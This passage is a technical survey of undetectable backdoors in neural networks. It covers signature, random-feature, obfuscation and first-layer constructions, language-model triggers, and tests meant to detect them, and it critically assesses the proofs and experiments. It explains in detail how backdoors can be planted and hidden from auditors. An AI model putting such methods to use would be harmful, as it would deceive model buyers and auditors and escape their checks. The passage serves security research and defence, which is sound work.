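A customer of the dishonest firm might compare the original loan application with the altered one and work out how to alter others. A backdoor is *non-replicable* if seeing such examples doesn't help the customer do this.

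In the real world, an attacker without the key has the model and can send inputs to someone who runs Activate on them. The attacker may choose each input after seeing the earlier results. In the ideal world, an attacker has only the model. Either attacker succeeds by producing two inputs within γ of each other that get different outputs. For every efficient real-world attacker, there must be an efficient ideal-world attacker whose chance of success is at most negligibly lower.

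The second input of the pair must not be one of the triggered inputs that the attacker received. Without this rule, the attacker could take a triggered input x′, find an unaltered point near it that gets the opposite output, and present the two as a new pair.

The definition compares the two worlds because a rule that nobody may ever find a new adversarial example would be impossible to satisfy. Most models have ordinary adversarial examples, which an attacker may find without any help. The guarantee is strongest when Train produces robust models, which have no adversarial examples. In that case, every input to the backdoored model can be triggered, but no efficient observer can produce a new triggered input without the key.

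The comparison also lets an ordinary weakness count as a backdoor. Suppose that Backdoor trains honestly and returns the model's weights as the key, which Goldwasser and colleagues allow, and that Activate runs a standard search for adversarial examples. If the search always succeeds within γ, this counts as a backdoor, although nobody has planted anything. It is white-box undetectable because the two training procedures are the same, and non-replicable because the ideal-world attacker can run the same search. These definitions exclude such weaknesses only if Train is robust or, as *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* requires, the key gives its holder an advantage.

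### A checksum with three blocks

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple construction that uses no cryptography. It divides the input's coordinates into n blocks and draws a secret bit for each block. It then computes a second bit for each block from the input, which is 1 if the block contains an odd number of non-negative values and 0 otherwise. If every computed bit matches the secret one, the checksum passes, and the model outputs the sign of one designated coordinate. Otherwise, the model outputs the original classifier's answer.

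Take three blocks of two numbers each, with the secret bits 1, 1, 0:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | 0.4, −1.2 | 0.7, 0.3 | −0.5, −0.9 |
| Non-negative values | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Block's bit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Secret bit | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the second block fails, and changing 0.3 to −0.3 makes it pass. Any input needs at most three sign changes to pass, one per block. A fixed input passes unchanged for exactly one of the eight possible sets of secret bits, so its chance of passing by accident is 1/8.

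If the designated coordinate is the first, the model now outputs +1. To get −1, the attacker changes 0.4 to −0.4, which breaks the first block, and then changes −1.2 to 1.2, which repairs it. With n blocks, the attacker needs at most n + 1 sign changes.

A 1/8 chance of an input passing the checksum by accident would ruin the classifier's accuracy, but with n = 2,048 blocks the chance falls to 2⁻²⁰⁴⁸. The checksum is already black-box undetectable, because someone who can only query the model has a probability of at most q · 2⁻ⁿ of finding a passing input in q queries.

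The extra circuit is visible in the network, so the checksum backdoor isn't white-box undetectable. It is also replicable, because every triggered input passes the checksum. An observer who knows the blocks can read all the secret bits from one triggered input, and other observers can learn the blocks from enough examples.

### Replacing the checksum with a signature

A digital signature scheme has two keys. The holder of the secret signing key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the public verification key can check it. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently forge a signature, even after seeing valid signatures on many messages of their choice.

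The second construction divides the input into a main part w, a single bit b and a string σ of n bits. The backdoored model f contains the verification key and works like this:

- If σ is a valid signature of (w, b), it outputs +1 when b = 0 and −1 when b = 1.
- Otherwise it outputs h(x), the honest model's answer.

The backdoor key is the signing key. Activate sets the bit b to choose the output, signs (w, b), and writes the n-bit signature into σ, so it changes at most n + 1 bits of the input. This works for any classifier with long enough inputs, and the attacker doesn't need the training data.

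The models f and h differ only on inputs with a valid signature. No efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature without the signing key, so querying f looks just like querying h, and the backdoor is therefore black-box undetectable. Even someone who reads all of f, including the verification key, can't find an input on which f and h differ.

However, that reader can see a verification circuit, which Train would not normally have produced, so the construction isn't white-box undetectable. An auditor with the weights might know for certain that the model has a backdoor and still be unable to trigger it. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to write one signature scheme as a four-layer network, which looks more like an ordinary trained network, but they could not prove that it is undetectable.

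Non-replicability follows from the security of the signatures. Suppose an attacker has collected many triggered inputs and produces a new pair of nearby inputs with different outputs. The new input can't contain a valid signature, because that would be a forgery. The scheme must also prevent new signatures on old messages, or the attacker could change only the signature bits of a triggered input. The pair must therefore come from an ordinary weakness of the model. An ideal-world attacker can find such a pair too, by generating new signing and verification keys, putting the verification key into the model, and using the signing key to answer the real-world attacker's requests.

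Further training may not remove this backdoor. Ordinary training data contain no valid signatures, so the verification circuit always gives the same answer and, in most natural designs, gradient descent doesn't change its weights. The definition doesn't require the backdoor to survive training, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be modified so that it does. They run three copies of the network in parallel and take a majority vote. Changing any one weight slightly then never changes the output, so the gradient is zero everywhere.

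Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a version for image classifiers. They hide a message and its signature in the lowest bits of certain pixels, where people can't see them. The message contains the image's correct label and a text the attacker chose. If the signature is valid, a separate circuit changes the classifier's output to the correct label minus one. The attack therefore also fits the standard definition with a label-shifting target.

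Goldwasser and colleagues sign the rest of the input, which ties each signature to one image. In the version by Ngo and colleagues, the signature covers only the text and the label. If many images share the same text, someone who knows the pixel positions could copy the hidden bits from a triggered photograph to a different one, and the signature would still be valid. The attack as described therefore seems to be replicable, although nobody can forge a signature.

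### A network whose weights look honest

For white-box undetectability, the backdoor can't be an extra part that an auditor might notice. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for a training method called Random Fourier Features, which uses a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes a feature

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)),

where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The method draws the numbers in gᵢ from a normal distribution and the phase bᵢ evenly between 0 and 1, and never trains them. It trains only the weights wᵢ of the output, which is the sign of the sum of all wᵢφᵢ(x).

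The attacker follows this method on the real data but draws the vectors gᵢ from a slightly different distribution. Each gᵢ still looks normally distributed, except that its inner product with the secret key lies very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, −1.5 or 3.5. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes" because the points lie in thin parallel layers.

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds the key to the input. For example, if ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ is 0.1 for some feature, the feature is cos(0.2π) ≈ 0.81. If the inner product of gᵢ with the key is 3.5, adding the key changes the feature to cos(7.2π) ≈ −0.81. Every feature changes sign in this way, because the key shifts each one by a half-integer, and any such shift reverses the sign of the cosine. The sum of the features therefore changes sign, and so does the output, provided that the original sum is not too close to zero,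 as Goldwasser and colleagues assume.

The proof of undetectability is by contradiction. Suppose an efficient test could distinguish backdoored networks from honest ones. Given vectors that are either normal or pancakes, one could use them as the gᵢ, train the output weights as usual, and run the test on the resulting network. This would efficiently distinguish normal vectors from pancakes, contradicting the assumption that doing so is impossible.

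The attacker tampers only with the random numbers. Even if the firm proves mathematically that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, the client could still receive a backdoored network unless the proof also covers the randomness.

However, the trigger is easy to steal because Activate adds the same key to every input. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor for a natural training method can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

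They also sketch a second white-box construction, for networks whose hidden units output the inner product if it is positive and zero otherwise. The attacker draws the weights with slightly more variance in one secret direction. Adding a multiple of that direction to the input raises the units' average output, which pushes the network's output over a threshold. This backdoor can only change −1 to +1, so its target label is fixed.

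Both white-box constructions need a single hidden layer and weights drawn from a known random distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this distribution gives the tester a natural baseline to compare the weights against, and that networks with many layers are harder to analyse because a change in one layer affects the next. It also describes later work by Kalavasis and colleagues, who extended white-box undetectability to arbitrary networks and language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that is still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes backdoors in language models that no efficient adversary can trigger without the key, even with the weights, but that aren't fully white-box undetectable. Like the signature construction, they show that hiding the trigger doesn't necessarily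 hide the backdoor.

### Why a yellow square is not undetectable

The definition sets no condition on the training data, so Backdoor may change the data, the weights or only the random numbers. It also doesn't require a fixed pattern or a target class. Activate may change each input differently, as it does when the backdoor uses signatures.

A BadNets patch can still satisfy the basic definition. If the traffic-sign task is reduced to two classes, "stop" and "speed limit", Backdoor poisons the data and trains the network, the key is the picture of the yellow square and its position, and Activate pastes the square onto the sign. If the norm counts changed pixels, γ only has to be the number of pixels in the square. S can include only stop signs, because adding the square to a speed-limit sign doesn't change the network's output. The trigger failed on about one stop sign in ten, so either S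 must also exclude those signs or the definition must allow a success rate below 100%.

This backdoor is detectable under the definition, even by a tester who can only query the network. The definition covers every efficient test, including those no real inspector would think of. One such test is to paste yellow squares onto stop signs and count how many the network classifies as speed-limit signs. The count is far higher for the backdoored network than for an honestly trained one.

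Choosing the pattern at random helps only if there are too many patterns to try. A black-and-white patch of 3 × 3 pixels can have 512 patterns and 676 positions in an image of 28 × 28 pixels, which makes 346,112 possible triggers, few enough for a computer to test them all. Even if the trigger can't be guessed, the poisoning may leave other traces, such as the loss of accuracy on clean speed-limit signs. Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoning is likely to be detectable, because existing statistical defences find traces of poisoned examples inside networks. This evidence comes from known attacks and doesn't rule out undetectable poisoning.

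### Differences from natural adversarial examples

A triggered input is often an adversarial example by definition, so Goldwasser and colleagues give four reasons why their backdoors are nevertheless different.

1. An attacker can plant a backdoor even if Train never produces models with adversarial examples. The result looks like a robust model, yet every input has a harmful neighbour.
2. Anyone may be able to exploit a natural adversarial example, but triggering the backdoor requires the key.
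3. Checking that the firm followed the training algorithm doesn't exclude a backdoor, because the attacker can hide it in the random numbers.
4. The changes are much smaller. They are about d^ε in size for inputs with d coordinates, where ε can be any small positive number, while natural adversarial examples need changes of about √d.

Because of the first difference, an efficient robustness certifier that accepted robust models would also have to accept their backdoored copies, no matter what robust training algorithm anyone invents. But the general construction is only black-box undetectable, so this argument applies only to certifiers that rely on queries. A certifier that reads the weights could reject any model with a signature circuit.

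The second difference is clear for signatures but weaker for random features, where one triggered input and its original together reveal the key. The third applies to the random-feature constructions and is probably the most practical of the four, because it shows that a client has to control the random numbers.

The fourth is less convincing. The √d figure comes from theorems in high-dimensional geometry showing that most points lie *at most* about that far from a class boundary. Particular classifiers can have much closer boundaries.

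Since γ limits the size of the change, a user can also remove such a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues average the model's scores over many copies of the input, each with random noise added. If the noise has standard deviation σ, two inputs at distance γ get averages that differ by at most about 3.84γ/σ. To keep the difference below 0.5, σ must be at least about 7.7 times γ. Adding more noise may make the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows σ can choose a larger γ.

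### What the guarantees assume

Each of these guarantees depends on an unproven assumption. The signature construction assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This is among the weakest assumptions in cryptography. The construction with extra variance in one direction relies on the planted clique conjecture. Under this conjecture, no efficient algorithm can reliably tell whether someone has picked a small group of nodes in a random network and connected them all to one another.

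The random-feature construction relies on the difficulty of two problems about lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, made up of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors. The first problem is to decide whether the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice is below a given length or longer than it by some large factor. The second is to find a full set of independent short vectors. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that no efficient quantum algorithm solves both problems for all lattices. Earlier work showed that anyone who could efficiently recognise pancakes could use a quantum computer to solve both.

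In November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm for lattice problems, which raises the question of whether this assumption still holds. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that cryptographers use both structured and generic lattices. Structured lattices have special algebraic properties that make encryption faster, and the new algorithm exploits this structure. Generic lattices lack these properties.

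The assumption about random features concerns arbitrary lattices, so the result doesn't affect it. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a group of cryptographers, reports no improved quantum or classical attack on unstructured lattices. It says that other findings by Anthropic strengthen the foundations of cryptography based on these lattices. An assumption about all lattices can also hold if some turn out to be easy, because it requires only that hard ones exist.

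Even for structured lattices, the new algorithm isn't efficient in the sense of the definition. Its running time grows like n^(log n), where n is the degree of the algebraic structure, which is faster than any polynomial. CIRG also mentions a classical attack on structured lattices whose running time is only slightly less than exponential.

The result could matter more to someone who builds the signature backdoor from one of the new US standards, such as ML-DSA, which uses structured lattices. The danger is theoretical for now, because CIRG estimates that using the new algorithm to break even the smallest version of ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, although it expects the attack to improve. An attacker could also switch to a signature scheme that doesn't use lattices.

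### The random-feature backdoor in practice

The original paper on these definitions contains proofs but no experiments. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the random-feature construction with two standard Python libraries and found that it needs no special cryptographic tools.

The paper's main test used inputs with 64 coordinates, a key that changes 10 of them, 1,200 features and 6,000 training examples. On clean inputs, the backdoored model was 68.8% accurate and a model trained without the backdoor was 68.4% accurate. Adding the key flipped 86.9% of the predictions, although the theorem guarantees that all of them will flip.

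The gap came from a tolerance that the proof leaves open. The inner product of each gᵢ with the key could be up to 0.1 away from a half-integer, and over 1,200 features these errors could add up to more than the classifier's margin. When Collins and colleagues tightened the tolerance to 0.001, the flip rate rose to between 99.8% and 99.9%. For larger keys, finding suitable vectors by random sampling would have taken tens of millions of attempts at this tolerance, so they derived a formula that produces them directly.

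They then ran six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the model's behaviour, and none showed a significant difference between the backdoored and the honest model. The difference didn't grow when they varied the share of coordinates in the key from 8% to 50%. As a control, they compared two honest models and again found no significant difference. This shows that the tests don't give false positives, but a model with a deliberately badly hidden backdoor would have been a better control, because it would have shown whether the tests can detect one.

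No such experiment can establish undetectability, because undetectability must hold against every efficient test. Collins and colleagues didn't try a tester who chooses each query based on earlier answers, and they say that their inputs, with at most 128 coordinates, may be too small for the lattice problems to be hard. They also point out that if the bank keeps its customers' applications, the same key will appear as the same change again and again, which is a risk for the attacker that the definition doesn't cover.

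One of their checks casts doubt on whether an attacker needs the real key. Adding a random fake key flipped 48.9% of the predictions. Collins and colleagues take this as evidence that only the real key works, but a shift with no effect would flip 0%. A rate near 50% means the prediction after a random shift is about as good as a coin toss. If the fake keys were the same size as the real one, and different fake keys act independently, someone without the key could flip a chosen prediction in about two attempts on average. That fits the calculation in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, which puts the backdoor strength of this construction below one.

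## Whether the key must give its holder an advantage

In the experiment by Collins and colleagues, a random fake key flipped about half of the predictions, so it is fair to ask how much the real key helps. The definition by Goldwasser and colleagues doesn't require the key holder to do better than anyone else. An honestly trained model can therefore count as backdoored if its key is its own description and Activate is an ordinary search for adversarial examples. A stricter form of undetectability wouldn't exclude this case, because Backdoor and Train are the same procedure and no test can tell their models apart, however long it runs.

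### The reply that honest models should be robust

Goldwasser and colleagues recommend applying their definition when Train, the training algorithm, produces models that are robust to adversarial examples. The search for adversarial examples then finds none, so the honestly trained model no longer counts as backdoored, but a planted backdoor still works.

This reply works because an undetectable backdoor leaves people without the key about as able to find adversarial examples as they would be on an honest model. Anyone can efficiently search a model for adversarial examples and check whether the search succeeded. If the search succeeded noticeably more often on backdoored models than on honest ones, it would expose the backdoor. The key is therefore valuable if honest models are robust, because outsiders can then almost never find adversarial examples. If honest models are fragile, outsiders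 will often succeed, and the definition leaves open whether the key adds anything.

However, the definition doesn't require Train to be robust, and no useful classifier is robust in the literal sense. If an approved loan application and a rejected one are 1,000 apart, we can test the midpoint, keep the half whose ends get different decisions, and repeat. After ten halvings, the ends are less than 1 apart and still get different decisions.

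The formal definition of non-replicability counts any pair of nearby inputs that the classifier labels differently as a success, wherever the pair lies in the input space. People without the key can nearly always find such a pair, so seeing triggered inputs can't improve their chances, and the condition holds automatically. It holds even for the random-feature backdoor, which Goldwasser and colleagues call highly replicable. A better definition would require the attacker to start from an input drawn from the data, since a good classifier can be stable around typical inputs without being stable everywhere.

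### Making the outsider's failure part of the definition

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa add the missing requirement that the key give its holder an advantage. They study large changes to the input that hardly alter the output, the reverse of the usual adversarial example, in which a small change to the input alters the output a lot. Their models take a list of n whole numbers and return a list of real numbers. Two different inputs *collide* within δ if their outputs are at most δ apart.

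A backdoor in their sense has to meet three conditions:

- **Statistical undetectability.** The total variation distance between backdoored and honest models tends to zero as the models grow. This distance is the largest advantage that any test can have, even with all the weights and unlimited time.
- **Collisions for the key holder.** For every input x, Activate returns a different input whose output is within δ₀ of the output for x.
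- **Near-collision resistance against everyone else.** An efficient algorithm with all the weights but no key has only a negligible chance of finding any two inputs that collide within δ₁.

The *backdoor strength* is δ₁/δ₀, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider a backdoor meaningful only if its strength exceeds 1. If the key always brings the outputs within 0.001 of each other and outsiders can't get any pair within 0.5, the strength is 500. The comparison is demanding because the key has to work on every input, while an outsider can choose the easiest pair.

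The honest model with a search attached no longer meets the definition. Its key is a description of the model, so anyone with the model can run Activate. If Activate always finds collisions within δ₀, outsiders can too, so near-collision resistance can hold only for a δ₁ below δ₀. The strength is then less than 1, whether or not Train is robust.

The definition must be limited to efficient outsiders, because an outsider with unlimited time could try every possible key, and then no backdoor would have a strength above 1.

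The definition has no equivalent of non-replicability, because the outsider sees only the model, not any triggered inputs. In the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues, as in the random-feature one, anyone who has one triggered input and its original can recover the key.

### Why the random-feature key is weak

Bogdanov and colleagues remark that the lattice-based backdoor from 2022 has a strength below one, meaning that someone without the key can efficiently make stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation and don't show why it is true, but a rough calculation suggests a reason.

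Each feature in that construction is a cosine of a random combination of the inputs. If we move an input by a random step of length L, the average correlation between its old and new features is exp(−2π²L²). For L = 0.5 this is about 0.7%, so the new features are nearly uncorrelated with the old ones and the new prediction is roughly a coin toss.

The real key can't be much shorter than 0.5, because its inner product with every feature vector has to be close to a half-integer, and the half-integers nearest to zero are −0.5 and 0.5. In the main test by Collins and colleagues, the key had a length of 2√10, or about 6.3, more than twelve times the random step. The key works on the first try, while a random step takes about two tries, but the key requires a much larger change.

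Their measurements fit this account, because the fake keys stayed at 49% to 50% even with the tighter tolerance that made the real key almost perfect. But the classifier may have been poor. Collins and colleagues note that two honest models with different random features make unrelated decisions on the same inputs. If each model were right on 68% of new inputs and their errors were independent, they would agree on about 57% of them, not 50%. The reported accuracy may therefore reflect the training examples, and predictions on new inputs may be close to guesses. Almost any large step would flip half the predictions of such a classifier, so the experiment doesn't show how well fake keys would work against a classifier that generalises well.

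### Hiding a key in the first layer

The construction by Bogdanov and colleagues works on networks whose first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of random numbers. The attacker draws a secret key z, a list of n values, each +1 or −1, and then draws each row of the matrix from the usual normal distribution, restricted to rows whose inner product with z is almost zero.

For example, the key (1, −1, 1, 1) and the row (0.5, 1.2, 0.4, 0.3) have an inner product of 0.5 − 1.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0. For the input (3, 5, 2, 7), the row gives 1.5 + 6 + 0.8 + 2.1 = 10.4. Adding the key changes the input to (4, 4, 3, 8), and the row still gives 2 + 4.8 + 1.2 + 2.4 = 10.4. If every row behaves like this, the later layers get almost the same numbers for both inputs and can't distinguish them.

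The proof needs three constraints on the network:

1. The first layer is a random matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n, and training never changes it.
2. The remaining layers neither shrink nor stretch distances by more than a bounded factor. Any collision then has to come from the first layer, where finding one is hard.
3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

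Bogdanov and colleagues defend each constraint as reasonable, and random first layers have established uses. But the constraint on the later layers excludes ordinary classifiers. A classifier with ten labels must reduce its internal representation to ten numbers, which maps many distant points close together. If the model returned only a label, any two photographs of cats would produce the same output, and nobody would need a key to find such a collision. The construction therefore suits embedding models, which turn an input into a long list of numbers for other programs to compare.

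A matrix made to fit a chosen key isn't distributed exactly like an honestly generated one. Many keys may fit the same matrix, and a matrix with twice the average number of keys is twice as likely to come up as it would be under honest generation. Most of the proof shows that the number of keys varies little from one matrix to the next when m is much smaller than n.

Honest matrices therefore usually have keys too. They are just as vulnerable as the backdoored ones, but nobody knows how to find their keys efficiently. In this construction, a backdoor is largely someone's knowledge about a model. Two suppliers could deliver identical weights, and only the one who chose the key before the weights could exploit them.

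### Small but not negligible

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the total variation distance is at most of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. They also give a simple test that achieves an advantage of this order, so the bound can't be improved much.

The test sums the squares of the entries in the first layer. In an honest row, the squares sum to n on average. A backdoored row has almost no component in the direction of the key, which lowers its average to about n − 1. Over the whole matrix, the difference is about m.

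For n = 10,000 and m = 100, √(m/n) is 0.1, so the best possible advantage is around 10 percentage points, ignoring constants and logarithms. The sum averages 1,000,000 for an honest matrix, with a standard deviation of about 1,414, and about 999,900 for a backdoored one. With a cutoff halfway between these averages, the simple test has an advantage of only about 3 points.

An inspector with one model learns almost nothing from this. But the advantage isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense, because it shrinks only as fast as the square root of m/n. If an inspector had 1,600 independently made models from the same supplier and added up their sums, the gap would grow to 2.8 standard deviations. The inspector could then judge correctly about 92% of the time by using a cutoff in the middle of that gap.

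This backdoor is therefore detectable under Goldwasser and colleagues' definition, since an efficient test has a non-negligible advantage. Statistical undetectability is stricter than that definition because it gives the tester unlimited time, but looser because it allows a larger advantage. It also doesn't depend on any unproven assumption, whereas the key holder's advantage relies on near-collision resistance, which assumes that certain lattice problems are hard.

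The guaranteed strength grows like 2^(n/m) divided by √(nm). With the same n and m, this is about 10³⁰/1,000 = 10²⁷, before losses in the later layers. A standard component called leaky ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by 0.01, and each layer that uses it lowers the guarantee by a factor of 100. After about 13 such layers, the theorem no longer guarantees a strength above 1. The cancellation also requires weights with nearly 30 decimal digits. Ordinary 32-bit weights have about seven, so rounding would limit the strength to far less than 10²⁷.

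### What the experiments add

Bogdanov and colleagues also planted a key in a small embedding network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 grey images of clothing. A simple classifier that used the network's output reached about 89% accuracy, against at most 84% for purely linear models. The network gave nearly the same output for an image of a boot with the key added as for the original image. Depending on the settings, these two outputs could be orders of magnitude closer together than its outputs for two ordinary images of the same class.

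This demonstration falls outside the range where the theorem is useful. The first layer had 784 columns and 256 rows, so √(m/n) is 0.57 and 2^(n/m) is only about 8. Bogdanov and colleagues leave a precise estimate of detectability at such sizes to later work.

They separately tested how hard it is to find a collision without the key, using single-layer networks with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 outputs. Adding the planted key changed the output by between 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Without the key, the best of three search methods found output changes of 0.03 to 0.13, so the key holder's changes were hundreds of millions of times smaller.

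But honest matrices of this size almost never have a key that good, so the statistical guarantee no longer applies. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether any *efficient* test could detect the difference. A fourth method, the lattice algorithm LLL, recovers the key if the cancellation is too exact. They tested it with up to 50 inputs and expect rounding errors to make it fail on larger matrices. That expected failure is weak evidence of security, because an attacker could use more precise arithmetic.

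### A backdoor without a target label

This kind of backdoor doesn't fit the trigger-and-target definition. The trigger function is τ(x) = x + z, but there is no target mapping η, because the key holder can't choose the output. The key only guarantees that the model gives nearly the same output for x + z as for x. Attack success rate can't be measured because there is no target label.

Adding the key changes each of the n coordinates by 1, so when n = 10,000 the input moves a distance of 100. This change may be invisible on a photograph, so the researchers added a larger multiple of the key to the clothing images. The harm comes when an image changes so much that the correct answer should change too, but the model still treats it as the original.

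Bogdanov and colleagues also propose using the key to prove ownership. The trainer reveals z, and anyone can check with two queries that the model gives nearly the same output for z as for an input of all zeros. Someone else who has the model can't efficiently produce such a z. Once z is revealed, anyone could reuse the proof, so Bogdanov and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the trainer prove they know z without revealing it.

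### Other extensions of the 2022 results

Other researchers have applied the idea of an undetectable backdoor to different models. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, scramble the whole network. Draguns and colleagues (2024) make the trigger in a language model hard to find, even if the tampering is visible. Two papers from May 2026 describe backdoors added to image classifiers that are already trained: *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, by Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, by Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues.

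The proofs in the table that concern efficient tests or efficient outsiders all assume that some computational problem is hard.

| Work | Honest models used for comparison | White-box undetectability | Key holder's advantage over outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Random-feature networks | Proved for efficient tests | Strength below one |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Networks with a fixed random first layer | Proved for all tests, with an advantage of order √(m/n) | Proved |
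| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network, obfuscated after training | Proved for efficient tests | Not compared with ordinary adversarial examples |
| Draguns and colleagues | Language models | Not fully achieved | No efficient outsider can set off the backdoor |
| Choudhary and colleagues | A trained network plus random noise | Proved for efficient tests, with an advantage that tends to zero | Not proved |
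| Eggen and colleagues | Ordinary trained networks | Conjectured and tested | Tested against clean models |

### Obfuscating every model

Goldwasser and colleagues considered obfuscation but judged that, used naively, it wouldn't give white-box undetectability. Kalavasis and colleagues make it work by comparing the backdoored network with an honest network that is also obfuscated. They assume that an honest supplier obfuscates every network before release to protect trade secrets and private training data.

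Their tool, indistinguishability obfuscation, turns a circuit into a scrambled one that computes the same function. If two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient test can distinguish their scrambled versions.

The attacker converts the trained network into a circuit and adds a trigger check. The circuit stores a 2λ-bit string that a pseudorandom generator produced from a secret λ-bit seed. The backdoor activates only if the least significant bits of the input contain a valid digital signature of the rest of the input and a seed that produces this string. The attacker then obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network.

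No efficient test can distinguish the stored string from truly random bits. At most 2^λ of the 2^(2λ) possible strings come from a seed, so if the string were random, it would almost certainly have no seed and no input could activate the backdoor. The circuit would then compute the same function as a clean one, and obfuscation would make the two indistinguishable, so the backdoor is undetectable. A backdoor that required only the seed would be replicable, so the attacker also requires a signature.

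The result applies to any training method, and the backdoor is white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the idea to language models by hiding the trigger in the wording of an ordinary-looking prompt. When the trigger is present, the output comes from a second, malicious model.

The drawback is that the reference is unusual, so a buyer who expects a normal, unscrambled network can reject an obfuscated one on sight. The work is also purely theoretical, and it doesn't establish that the key gives its holder an advantage. Outsiders can still query the scrambled model and look for ordinary adversarial examples, and the definition doesn't compare these with what the key provides.

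Draguns and colleagues made nearly the opposite trade-off. According to Eggen and colleagues, Draguns's team compiles cryptographic functions directly into a language model's weights, which gives the key holder a clear advantage but does not fully hide the tampering.

### Backdoors in classifiers that are already trained

For an already trained network, nobody knows the distribution of honest weights, so a proof has no obvious reference distribution to compare the backdoored weights with. Choudhary and colleagues construct one by adding random noise to some of the clean network's weights. Their backdoored network has the same kind of noise plus a faint pattern along secret directions, each of which involves only a few coordinates. A small pattern added to the image pushes the network's internal representation along the first secret direction, and the later layers pass this signal on to the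 target label.

Choudhary and colleagues prove that distinguishing the noisy clean network from the noisy backdoored one is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a slight excess of variance along an unknown direction with few nonzero coordinates. Eggen and colleagues object that, with noise added, the clean network's weights no longer resemble naturally occurring ones. Choudhary and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that it doesn't matter. Under a condition on the clean network's margins, every noisy copy of it gives the same labels as the original, so a correct detector would have to accept the copies and reject the backdoored network, which no efficient detector can do reliably.

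This argument rules out a detector that is right about every possible model, but a buyer doesn't need one. If honest suppliers never add such noise, a detector that rejects all noisy networks makes no mistakes in practice.

The experiments also fit poorly with the theorem. On CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time for all three architectures, but accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. If the noisy reference gives the same labels as the original, it has the same accuracy, and a tester who knows that figure could detect the backdoor by measuring accuracy, since the standard error is only 0.3 points with 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 90%. If the noise itself caused the drop, the reference doesn't give the same labels. The theorem concerns networks of growing size and may still be correct, but at least one of its conditions seems to fail in these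 tests.

Choudhary and colleagues also ran three existing detectors, including Neural Cleanse, whose average advantage was 0.12. Those detectors do badly, but a test designed for this attack might do better.

Eggen and colleagues strengthen a direction inside the network that already separates two classes, then search for a change to the image that pushes the image along that direction. They conjecture, but don't claim to prove, that no practical test can distinguish the modified network from an ordinary one if the inspector has no clean model for comparison.

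Their results include a useful check on the key's value, because they tried the same triggered images on the clean networks. Over 16 combinations of network, dataset and class pair, the average success rate was 93% with the backdoor and 53% without it. The difference varied widely:

| Network and task | Clean network | Backdoored network |
|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, one type of blood cell to another | 0% | 89% |
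| ResNet18, ship to truck | 33% | 93% |
| Vision Transformer, car to truck | 91% | 95% |

In the car-to-truck case, the tampering added only 4 points to what the altered image achieved without it. Even this may overstate the backdoor's contribution, because Eggen and colleagues optimised the images for the backdoored networks, and images optimised for the clean networks could have worked better on them.

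The key isn't very secret either. It comes from the boundary between two classes, and Eggen and colleagues accept that a strong adversary could estimate it. They conclude that such channels exist in all trained networks and that an attacker only has to find them. Such a backdoor is close to the honest model combined with a search, which the strength requirement was meant to exclude.

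## Definitions that compare a model with a clean function

The cryptographic definitions compare a suspect model with all the models that an honest training algorithm might have produced. Definitions from learning theory use a simpler reference, a single clean function. They define a backdoor as a departure from that function on inputs so rare that ordinary testing almost never includes them.

If two functions differ on one input in a million, 100,000 random tests will miss every difference about 90% of the time. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) derives limits on how well testers can do against such rare triggers, of any form, when they can only query the model.

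### Room for a second rule

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, by Naren Manoj and Avrim Blum, studies data poisoning of binary classifiers. It compares the learned classifier with a true classifier h*, which labels every input correctly. The learner chooses from a fixed class of classifiers H that contains h*, and picks one with the fewest errors on the training data.

The trigger function τ must keep the correct label of practically all ordinary inputs, so h*(τ(x)) = h*(x). The attacker picks a target label t, a trigger function and a number m, then takes m random inputs whose correct label isn't t, adds the trigger, labels them t and puts them in the training set. The attack succeeds if

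- some classifier in H fits the clean and poisoned examples together without error, and
- with high probability, the learner's classifier gives t on nearly all triggered inputs from the other class, however many clean examples the learner has.

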